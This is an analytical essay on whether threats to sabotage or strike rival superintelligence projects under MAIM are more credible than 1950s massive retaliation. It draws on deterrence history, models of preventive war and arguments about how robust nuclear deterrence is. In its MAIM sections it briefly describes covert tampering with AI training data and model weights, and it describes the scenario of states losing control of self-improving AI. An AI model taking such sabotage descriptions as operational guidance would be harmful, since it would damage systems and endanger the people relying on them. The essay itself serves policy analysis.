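# Whether Existential Stakes Make Threats Against AI Projects More Credible Than Massive Retaliation Was

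## Massive retaliation and today's threats against AI projects

In January 1954, the United States announced the policy usually called massive retaliation. It threatened to answer even limited aggression with nuclear attack at places of its own choosing. The aim was to protect allies and friendly governments along the borders of the Soviet Union and China without keeping an army in each of them. Critics replied within the year that nobody would believe the threat, because Americans would not think the places it covered were worth starting a nuclear war over.

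Some strategists now expect the great powers to threaten attacks on each other's projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known version of this idea, from 2025, is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. People who find such threats believable say the old objection to massive retaliation does not apply, since a rival's superintelligence would endanger the survival of the state making the threat. How far that is right depends partly on details that the two names leave out. American policy in the 1950s was less crude than the name "massive retaliation" suggests, and MAIM covers several quite different kinds of attack.

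### What Dulles announced

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, set out the policy of massive retaliation in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 12 January 1954. He complained that the United States had spent years reacting to emergencies. If it met every attack locally, he argued, the enemy could pick the time, place and method, and American forces had to be ready to fight anywhere from the Arctic to the tropics. Security already cost more than $50 billion a year, and the government expected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954, even with taxes close to wartime levels. Dulles thought Moscow wanted this financial strain, and he quoted Lenin on driving opponents to "practical bankruptcy".

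His remedy was to rely mainly on the capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". He compared this to how householders lock their doors but count on a police force that can punish burglars, rather than posting an armed guard in every home.

The savings were to come from cutting troops. Barlow (1972) reports in *Massive Retaliation*, a monograph for the US Army War College, that the Korean War had expanded the armed forces from about 1.5 million people to 3.6 million, and the army from 10 divisions to 20. President Truman's last budget put $46.3 billion into the military and ran a deficit of $9.9 billion, which the new administration set out to close. A division in Korea could defend only Korea, but the bombers the United States already had could threaten retaliation for attacks in many places. Jones (2008), in *Targeting China*, quotes the policy paper behind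 the change, adopted by the National Security Council in October 1953, under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons in a war "as available for use as other munitions". The first cuts in overseas troops were to fall in East Asia.

Dulles hedged his threat. He never directly mentioned nuclear weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation* (2013) points out. He said that local defence would always matter, and he did not claim to have a "magic formula" against every Communist success. Barlow counts ten elements in the speech, including foreign aid and a strategic reserve, and thinks that its famous phrase has misled people ever since. The phrase also confused people at the time. According to *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), in the Teaching American History collection, by March the vice president had defended the doctrine, the country's top military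 officers had explained most of it away, and Eisenhower had denied that it was new.

Private planning was closer to what the nickname "massive retaliation" suggests. Jones describes a National Security Council meeting on 3 December 1953 about how to respond if the Communists attacked again in Korea. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a massive atomic air strike on Chinese forces. Eisenhower agreed that America should hit China wherever it would hurt most, including Peking. Dulles hesitated, warning that an all-out war with China might bring in the Soviet Union and would isolate the United States from its allies. Less than six weeks later, in a speech in New York, he publicly described a policy of retaliation at places of America's choosing.

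### Kaufmann's objection

Strategists call a threat credible to the extent that its target believes the threatener can and would carry it out. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, describes credibility as perceived capability plus perceived will. In 1954, few people doubted that the United States was capable of massive retaliation, so the argument was about whether it had the will.

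William Kaufmann, a political scientist then at Princeton, made the most elaborate case against massive retaliation in a November 1954 essay, "The Requirements of Deterrence". *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li 2018) quotes his test, which requires the enemy to believe that America is able to act, that the harm it inflicts would outweigh the prize, and that it would carry out its threat. Kaufmann thought that massive retaliation failed this test, and his best evidence was the Korean War. The United States had just fought there for three years and suffered 137,000 casualties without using the bomb, so anyone who had watched that war would expect the same restraint in the next one.

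If a threat works, the threatener loses little. If the other side ignores it, the threatener must choose between carrying it out and backing down. When carrying it out means nuclear war and backing down means losing a border province, backing down is plainly the smaller loss, and the other side can work that out in advance. A bigger punishment can therefore make a threat less credible. Kaufmann wrote in 1956 that even a hundred Koreas would be less damaging than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. *William W. Kaufmann* (2009), an obituary by a former student, reports that by 1961 the official American response to a Soviet invasion anywhere in the non-Communist world, even one without nuclear weapons, was to launch 3,423 bombs and warheads and kill some 285 million people.

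According to the same obituary, Kaufmann expected the threat to lose its credibility once the Soviets had enough nuclear weapons to fire back. His objection was therefore partly a forecast, and it fitted China badly, because China had no nuclear weapons in the 1950s and, as Jones notes, no direct means of retaliating. But an American president could also hold back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese Communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and many of Eisenhower's advisers thought that only atomic bombs could save it. Eisenhower refused to use them, and the National Park Service's *The Problem of Massive Retaliation* quotes him as saying, "You boys must be crazy." He thought the weapons too destructive for a limited conflict, and perhaps too damaging politically to use at all. The garrison fell on 7 May, less than four months after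 Dulles's speech.

Dulles relied on deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening harm beyond the failure of the act itself. For example, he warned that a new attack in Korea might bring a response outside Korea. Kaufmann preferred deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. He thought that enough well-trained troops near the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea, could have stabilized the front at the start of the war. This kind of threat is easier to believe because troops who are attacked will fight back in any case, so nobody has to make a new and terrible decision.

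Massive retaliation was also hard to make credible because it was mostly extended deterrence, a threat made to protect an ally rather than the threatener's own territory. A government rarely needs to announce that it will defend its own soil, but it has to work to persuade others that it will defend an ally's. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, built a nuclear policy on that doubt.

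US Army officers eagerly passed around Kaufmann's essay, partly out of self-interest, since a strategy built on bombers left the army with little to do. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations describes massive retaliation as requiring a "leap of faith" from the adversary, which had to believe that Washington would answer a small attack with a step that looked more and more like suicide. Critics went on to propose threats closer in size to the provocation. Sir Anthony Buzzard, a retired British admiral, called his version graduated deterrence, and the Kennedy administration took office in 1961 with another version, called flexible response.

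### Quemoy and Hungary

The popular verdict is that massive retaliation was a bluff and that events exposed it. The events are less clear than that.

Quemoy is a group of small islands close to the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept after losing the mainland and retreating to Taiwan. Communist China shelled the islands in 1954–55 and again from August 1958. Losing them would have embarrassed Washington and hurt Chiang, but it would not have endangered any American city. The Eisenhower administration still came close to nuclear war over them. *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020) reports that the Joint Chiefs selected targets and positioned munitions, that Eisenhower obtained Chiang's consent to nuclear use, and that Dulles and Vice President Nixon threatened China in public. Schelling later said this was the only time since 1945 that the United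 States might really have used the bomb.

China never invaded Taiwan, and the American officials involved concluded that their threats had prevented it. Paul Smith of the Naval War College still agrees with them about 1958 in *A lesson from 1958 could help deter China from taking Taiwan*, published in Defense One. He gives much of the credit to Dulles's statement of 4 September 1958. In it, Dulles noted that a treaty bound the United States to help defend Taiwan, and that Congress had authorised the president to protect "related positions" such as Quemoy. Smith also approves of the statement's conciliatory phrases, which offered Beijing a way to stop without losing face.

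The 2020 study, which draws on Chinese and Soviet archives, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the study, China's leaders did not intend to attack Taiwan in those years and would have suffered a nuclear attack rather than accept demands they found intolerable, and Eisenhower's willingness to negotiate ended the crisis. The study has the better evidence because it addresses Beijing's intentions, and Smith offers no evidence about them. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether a threat prevented an invasion or nobody had planned one.

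But the episode is also a problem for Kaufmann's argument, because American leaders seem to have been quite ready to use nuclear weapons for stakes far below national survival. They were ready partly because Eisenhower saw little risk that the Soviets would retaliate on China's behalf. The archives suggest he was wrong about this as well, so a threat can be sincere because the person making it has misjudged the danger.

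Hungary is the other standard example. In the autumn of 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising there and the United States did not intervene. Schelling's explanation is that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, to make Hungary seem "not worth the risk". Washington had neither committed to defend Hungary nor threatened to retaliate over it, so its inaction does not show that massive retaliation had failed. Barlow recounts that in 1953 the administration had considered "roll back", or supporting insurgency inside the Soviet sphere. Its planners instead recommended containment, together with a line that Communist expansion must not cross. Hungary was already on the Soviet side of that line. Its case does illustrate how little nuclear risk Washington would run for a cause it favoured.

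Barlow reviews the crises from Korea to Lebanon and concludes that the strategy worked. But he credits conventional forces along with nuclear ones, so his verdict is only weak support for the nuclear threat alone. That threat was most plausible as a response to a Soviet advance into Western Europe, which never happened. Kaufmann found a real weakness in the policy, but the history does not show that it made the policy fail.

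### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They claim that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and that states which understand this will not make such a bid. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

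Under MAIM, the states strong enough to make the threat make it against one another. In practice, these are chiefly the United States and China. In the main illustration, the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and China acts without waiting for the result. An American president might well be the target of this threat, whereas in the 1950s Dulles was making one.

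Two dangers are supposed to provoke the attack. A state in a hurry might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" and others call a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so great that its holder can get its way against every rival and keep that position. Such a lead could come, for example, from AI that locates all of an opponent's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or from an effective missile defence.

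*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about fully automated AI research, which it calls "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state that pursued this as fast as it could would probably lose control of the process.

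Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

- Espionage comes at the bottom. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage is next. Insiders tamper with training data or with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while hackers quietly degrade its training. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.
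- Overt cyberattacks go after the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that feed them.
- Kinetic attacks, meaning physical ones such as missile strikes, hit the data centres themselves. The authors consider these "likely unnecessary".
- Broader hostilities stand at the top, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists, and governments only have to recognise it. The paper also advises states on how to keep MAIM stable. They should build large data centres far from cities, avoid burying them in bunkers, and accept inspections, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They should also make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance. Dulles, by contrast, preferred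 in 1954 to keep the enemy guessing about when, where and how America would respond.

### Three threats under one name

Arguments about MAIM often go wrong because people have threats at different levels of escalation in mind. There are at least three such threats, and a state could be credible about one but not the others.

Sabotaging the project is the mildest of these threats. It is deterrence by denial, because it aims to make the project fail or finish late. It need not kill anyone, and because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, the victim may never be sure that an attack took place. The attacker therefore has little to lose by carrying out the threat, which makes it easy to believe, whether or not sabotage would stop a determined rival.

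A conventional strike on data centres also works by denial, but it means firing missiles at another country's territory. Strategists would call it a preventive strike, an attack made to stop a rival from gaining a capability before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that above-ground data centres currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles, so the main doubt is whether a government would be willing to launch them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either would have to expect some reply if it bombed the other's most valuable laboratories.

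Another threat is nuclear or wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose a nuclear attack on anyone's AI project, but they do write of states "climbing up existing escalation ladders", and between Washington and Beijing those ladders end in the use of nuclear weapons. Threatening such a war is deterrence by punishment, and it is the only one of the three threats that resembles Dulles's.

Kaufmann's objection is therefore very weak against a threat to corrupt a training run, which would be about as risky and expensive for the attacker as other covert operations that states already carry out. The objection is as strong against a threat of nuclear war as it was in 1954, unless the higher stakes make that threat more credible. A threat to launch missiles at a data centre falls between the two, and its credibility depends on how likely the fighting is to stop after the strike.

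## The case that survival stakes make the threat believable

Kaufmann objected that massive retaliation risked enormous losses over small stakes. People who find threats against AI projects credible think the stakes are now much higher, because a state that lets a rival build superintelligence may not survive.

Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended it against critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. The argument has four steps:

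1. A rival that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it or keep control.
2. Both outcomes endanger the survival of other states.
3. Nothing the rival promises beforehand can remove the danger.
4. An attack on the unfinished project can remove it, or at least reduce it.

If all four steps hold, a threatened state has a strong reason to attack, and its rival can work that out before starting.

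### Danger whether or not the rival keeps control

Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival is more likely to lose control of its AI if it fully automates AI research, because humans would oversee so little of the work. They quote Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who observed that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Even the rival's allies would have good reason for alarm, they write, because a loss of control would endanger them too.

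If the rival keeps control, it would be the only state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers, and it might quickly invent "superweapons", such as much better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about the speed of invention than about any one weapon. Most military gaps between great powers are harmful but bearable. But a state that could develop and field new weapons much faster than anyone else could respond might dominate its rivals completely, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.

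These two possibilities leave the builder with no easy way to calm its neighbours. A country with a dangerous technology can usually reassure others by handling it competently. With superintelligence, competence makes an accident less likely but domination more likely, since Beijing would fear a system that reliably obeys Washington. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that if American superintelligence escaped control, it could disempower both China and the United States, which for China would be no better than American dominance.

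Some strategists doubt that either danger is so large, but the threat is sincere if the leaders making it believe in the danger.

Analysts also dispute who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for total dominance much better, and that sabotaging the bid is self-defence. The dispute matters for credibility as well as ethics, because a government can more easily order an attack that it can present as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect that to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their forecast may prove right, but a president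 who bombed foreign data centres today to stop a piece of research would find it hard to justify the attack.

### Why a promise of restraint would not be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for one. The theory of preventive war offers a reason that would apply even if both governments were honest and understood each other perfectly.

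The theory starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so two states that fight and then settle could both have done better by agreeing to a similar settlement without fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for why rational governments still go to war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain.

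Imagine that one state will be much stronger than its neighbour next year. It would like to promise not to take advantage, and the neighbour would like to accept. But no court or police force can hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more. Both governments already know this. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, calls the guarantee "worthless once the rising state achieves a dominant position". The neighbour must therefore choose between fighting while it still has a decent chance of winning and living later with terms it cannot refuse.

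The declining state fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His main example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which Vienna and Berlin thought might break up Austria-Hungary, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Similarly, Beijing could have reason enough to act if it expected to give way to an America with superintelligence on Taiwan, then on trade, and eventually on who governs China, without believing that America would bomb it.

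Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone produced the First World War, although he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. His reason is that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war, but other causes also contributed.

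How large must the coming shift in power be? The political scientist Robert Powell gives a simple condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states dispute something of value, such as territory. Let Δ be the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase, and let d be the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state does better by fighting immediately when:

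Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a tenth of the value, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points is enough to make fighting rational. If it would destroy a third, the shift must exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

Superintelligence might shift power about as much as anything could, which supports the survival argument. But an all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over, so in Powell's model no state would deliberately choose such a war to stop a rival from rising. A strike that might lead to nuclear war is easier to justify, because the expected destruction depends on how likely the war is.

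The speed at which power shifts also matters. While a rising state is still weak, it can try to buy off its neighbour with concessions, but it can't hand over more than it has today, and it can't credibly promise much for later. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Slow economic growth rarely causes so large a shift, but a project that fits a decade of research into a year plausibly could.

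Economic growth is also a poor model for superintelligence because a state would have to build it deliberately. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, then both at Yale, argued in a 2014 article in the journal *International Organization* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments. In their model, if a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and no war takes place. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret, and its rival may attack on mere suspicion. MAIM relies on the investment being visible, which is one reason the proposal calls for inspections. When investment can be hidden, the model also implies that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that were not arming at all.

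Perhaps a state could make its promises binding. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as past great powers did when they let one another make matching territorial gains. A country ahead in AI could share its models or chips, though it would lose much of the lead it had been racing for.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine what the United States could do while keeping its lead. They see two main obstacles. First, a government might stake money or its reputation on a promise, but a penalty that looks heavy today could look trivial to a state that dominates the world, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had superintelligence and then break its word. Second, even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office to people with other plans, especially once overwhelming power is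 within reach. Their proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Delaney mentions a similar idea, in which the AI would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the safeguard. He still finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind the United States once international pressure had stopped working on it.

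Patell and Guest agree that restraint is hard to prove when everyone is certain that America will gain overwhelming power. But they point out that Hendrycks and Khoja, who claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, never consider that the rival might try to earn trust by showing restraint. In practice, China would be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage was possible, whether the United States was close to one, how long it would last, and whether Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. This is a fair criticism, and it weakens the third step of the argument, because a promise only has to make the danger small enough that attacking is not worth the risk.

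### Striking before the loss

The argument from timing is about what a strike would accomplish. If China had captured Quemoy in 1958 and the United States had then bombed Chinese cities, the bombing would not have brought the islands back. At best, America would have gained a reputation for carrying out its threats, which might have helped it in the next crisis. Deterrence by punishment always has this weakness, because the threat has already failed by the time it must be carried out, and the threatener then has good reasons to let the matter drop.

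A strike on an unfinished AI project could still prevent the loss. If the threat fails to deter and the rival starts building, the threatener has as much reason to attack as before, because destroying the project is useful in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja make this their main distinction between MAIM and mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical article in AI Frontiers, draws the same distinction. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the attacker doesn't have to be identifiable. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the victim never learns who did it, whereas anonymous punishment teaches the victim very little.

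A state threatening an AI project also faces a deadline. Governments often avoid carrying out threats by putting them off, and a state that has lost some islands can put off its revenge indefinitely. But a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may no longer be able to attack. Leaders who believe this have a reason not to delay. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that it could take only days or weeks, in which case the chance to act might pass before a government had decided whether to attack.

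The contrast with the 1950s is less sharp than this makes it sound. While Chinese troops were still crossing to Quemoy, American forces could have used nuclear weapons to try to save the islands. So the argument from timing counts against threats to retaliate afterwards, but not against every nuclear threat Eisenhower made.

Acting early also has a drawback. A government that attacks a data centre has to rely on a forecast of what the AI systems inside would have become, whereas a Communist landing on Quemoy would have been plainly visible.

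### Weighing the strike against the war it might start

Whether a threat is worth carrying out depends on how much danger the strike would remove and how much it would create. The risk removed, r, is how much the strike lowers the chance of the loss that the threatener fears. The risk created, q, is the chance that the strike itself leads to a war that destroys the threatener. It covers only the extra risk, since the two sides might have gone to war anyway. Carrying out the threat makes sense when:

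r × (the feared loss) > q × (the loss from a ruinous war)

The following example uses invented numbers. Losses are on a scale where 100 is the end of the state, and both strikes have the same chance of starting a ruinous war.

| | Saving Quemoy | Stopping an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Feared loss | 2 | 100 |
| Chance of that loss without a strike | 1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of that loss after a strike | 0 | 0.1 |
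| Risk removed (r) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss avoided | 2 | 50 |
| Risk created (q) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss from war | 30 | 30 |

The Quemoy example favors massive retaliation, because it assumes that a nuclear strike would certainly save islands that would otherwise certainly fall. Even so, the strike would do fifteen times as much harm as it prevents. The strike on the AI project is half as effective at removing the danger it targets, but its benefits outweigh its harms by 50 to 30, so the survival argument works on these numbers.

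Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because a war that destroys the state leaves nothing for a superintelligence to destroy. Without this double counting, the strike cuts the state's total risk of ruin from 60% to 37%, which makes the case for striking a little stronger.

The same test helps explain why Eisenhower came so close to nuclear war over Quemoy. With a feared loss of only 2, a strike makes sense if the chance of a ruinous war is below 1 in 50. If Eisenhower thought Soviet retaliation was that unlikely, he could sincerely have threatened nuclear war over small islands. For the AI project, a strike makes sense if the chance is below 1 in 2. Survival stakes therefore let a state tolerate far more danger, but a threat over something minor can also be sincere if the threatener feels safe enough.

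What happens if the stakes rise further? When the feared loss and the war would each mean the end of the state, both sides of the test contain the same number, and it cancels. The test becomes:

r > q

It makes no difference whether the end of the state counts as 100 or 1 million. If the rival can rebuild so quickly that a strike cuts the chance of ruin only from 0.6 to 0.4, then r is 0.2 while q is still 0.3, and the strike is a mistake even though the state's survival is at stake. The strike is also a mistake if it works as well as in the table but has a 0.6 chance of starting a ruinous war. Kaufmann objected that the prize in massive retaliation was too small. Existential stakes remove that objection, but a strike can still create more danger than it removes.

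Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of two players racing to deploy human-level or better AI. In his model, a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. A player that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between waiting and deploying. The model covers only racing, so it doesn't show whether anyone would attack, but it suggests that describing the shared danger in more frightening terms may not stop a race. Tan finds that a penalty falling only on the player that deploys can help, and sabotage would be roughly that kind of penalty. But to remove the problem entirely in his model, the penalty must be twice the loss from the catastrophe, which is more than sabotage could plausibly impose.

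The cancellation also assumes that losing to a superintelligent rival is as bad as nuclear war. An uncontrolled AI that killed everyone would be at least as bad, but subjugation is harder to compare. Delaney counts China as nearly totally disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power, and in either case most Chinese people could still be alive. If leaders put that loss at 60 instead of 100, the strike in the table avoids an expected loss of 30 and creates an expected loss of 30, so striking is neither better nor worse than not striking. Rulers may well consider the end of their own rule a greater loss than their citizens would.

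Credibility also depends on what the rival believes about the threatener's estimates. A state could be quite sure that r is larger than q and still fail to deter a rival that thinks the state is bluffing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk war if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself at explosive speed, and they compare this to the nuclear risk the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. Under the test, such evidence matters because a strike can't remove more danger than leaders think is there. If leaders put the chance of ruin at 0.2, even a perfect strike has an r of only 0.2, which isn't worth a 0.3 chance of a ruinous war.

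Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a preventive war over human-level AI is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The second judgment fits poorly with the survival argument, which implies that the most determined attacks would come from the state that is falling behind. A possible explanation is that a state that already has advanced AI expects less retaliation, so its q is lower.

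Delaney estimates that if China expected to be almost completely disempowered, there is about a 60% chance it would do enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months. That figure includes cyberattacks, which carry much less risk of war than missiles do, and he thinks China would be far less likely to use more violent methods. So even if China saw its survival at stake, he leaves about a 40% chance that it would not cause a six-month delay by any means.

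## The case that the danger is too uncertain to justify a war

People who find threats against AI projects believable assume that even a nuclear-armed state could lose everything if a rival built superintelligence. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt this. They expect that a state able to destroy its rival's cities would keep its independence, however good the rival's AI became. If they are right, the 60% chance of ruin without a strike used in the invented example of the AI project is a large overestimate.

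James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems explains why promises may fail to prevent a war, is one of the sceptics. He gives his reasons in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection. Fearon writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence.

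### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Until 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear missile can destroy the cities while the army is still intact. Fearon takes this point from Schelling and thinks the change has made military and economic superiority much less useful. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and without nuclear weapons it would be nearly helpless against a determined great power. With them it is quite safe from invasion, and America's superiority has not made the Kim regime stop its weapons programme.

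Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A China without superintelligence could still refuse American demands about who governs China, because its leaders would care about that more than Americans would.

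This weakens the idea that a threatened state must act before the project is finished. If China expects its nuclear forces to keep working, it can wait and risk war only if Washington demands something intolerable. Bombing a data centre would risk war now to prevent a demand that may never come.

Fearon argues that AI could remove this protection only by letting its owner either destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or shoot down nearly every weapon that survived. He thinks neither is likely.

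### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack on the real targets. If the attack had 1,000 separate steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. That figure is too low, since a real plan would have backups, but a real attacker would not know how reliable each step was. Fearon can't see how even a very capable AI could estimate the odds of success for something so complicated and untried.

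The defender can also make the attack harder by building decoys, and a general can choose a route by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every real target may be more than any computer can do.

To guard against hacking, governments already keep nuclear command systems largely "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks. Fearon thinks they could isolate these systems more strictly and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to bomb them or overthrow the government.

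A defence against missiles would face similar problems. Some newer missiles change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Nuclear bombs also don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon points out that a country worried about a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or leave them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

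Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs* and explained it further in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would fail. Killing the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the crew to retaliate if Britain is destroyed. Winter-Levy also mentions American talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

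AI could also help the side that is hiding. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests AI might insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed, or steer underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. According to the essay, any decisive lead in this contest would probably be short and hard to recognise at the time.

Fearon's one large exception is an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. It would get around every countermeasure, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not then be among the five most pressing problems. He refuses to argue about an AI that can do anything physics allows, since no policy could guard against it. That is sensible, but his countermeasures are the ones people can think of today, and a superintelligence might find attacks that nobody has thought of.

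His argument affects both sides of the test for whether a strike makes sense. If nuclear forces are as hard to destroy as he thinks, American superintelligence endangers China less, so a strike removes less risk and r is lower. The United States could also retaliate for the strike, so q stays high. Even if AI might eventually make nuclear forces vulnerable, a strike on an unfinished project would come before then, so the attacker would still face retaliation to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

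### Whether a large lead could change this

According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, but if AI undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is winning. The survival argument therefore depends heavily on how likely AI is to undermine deterrence.

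*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks such strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and making weapons, and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth.

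A country with a large lead in AI could then afford military systems that now seem extravagant. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, lasers would search the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would follow any submarines detected. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target the missiles that survived a disarming strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one. The other country could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than to stop.

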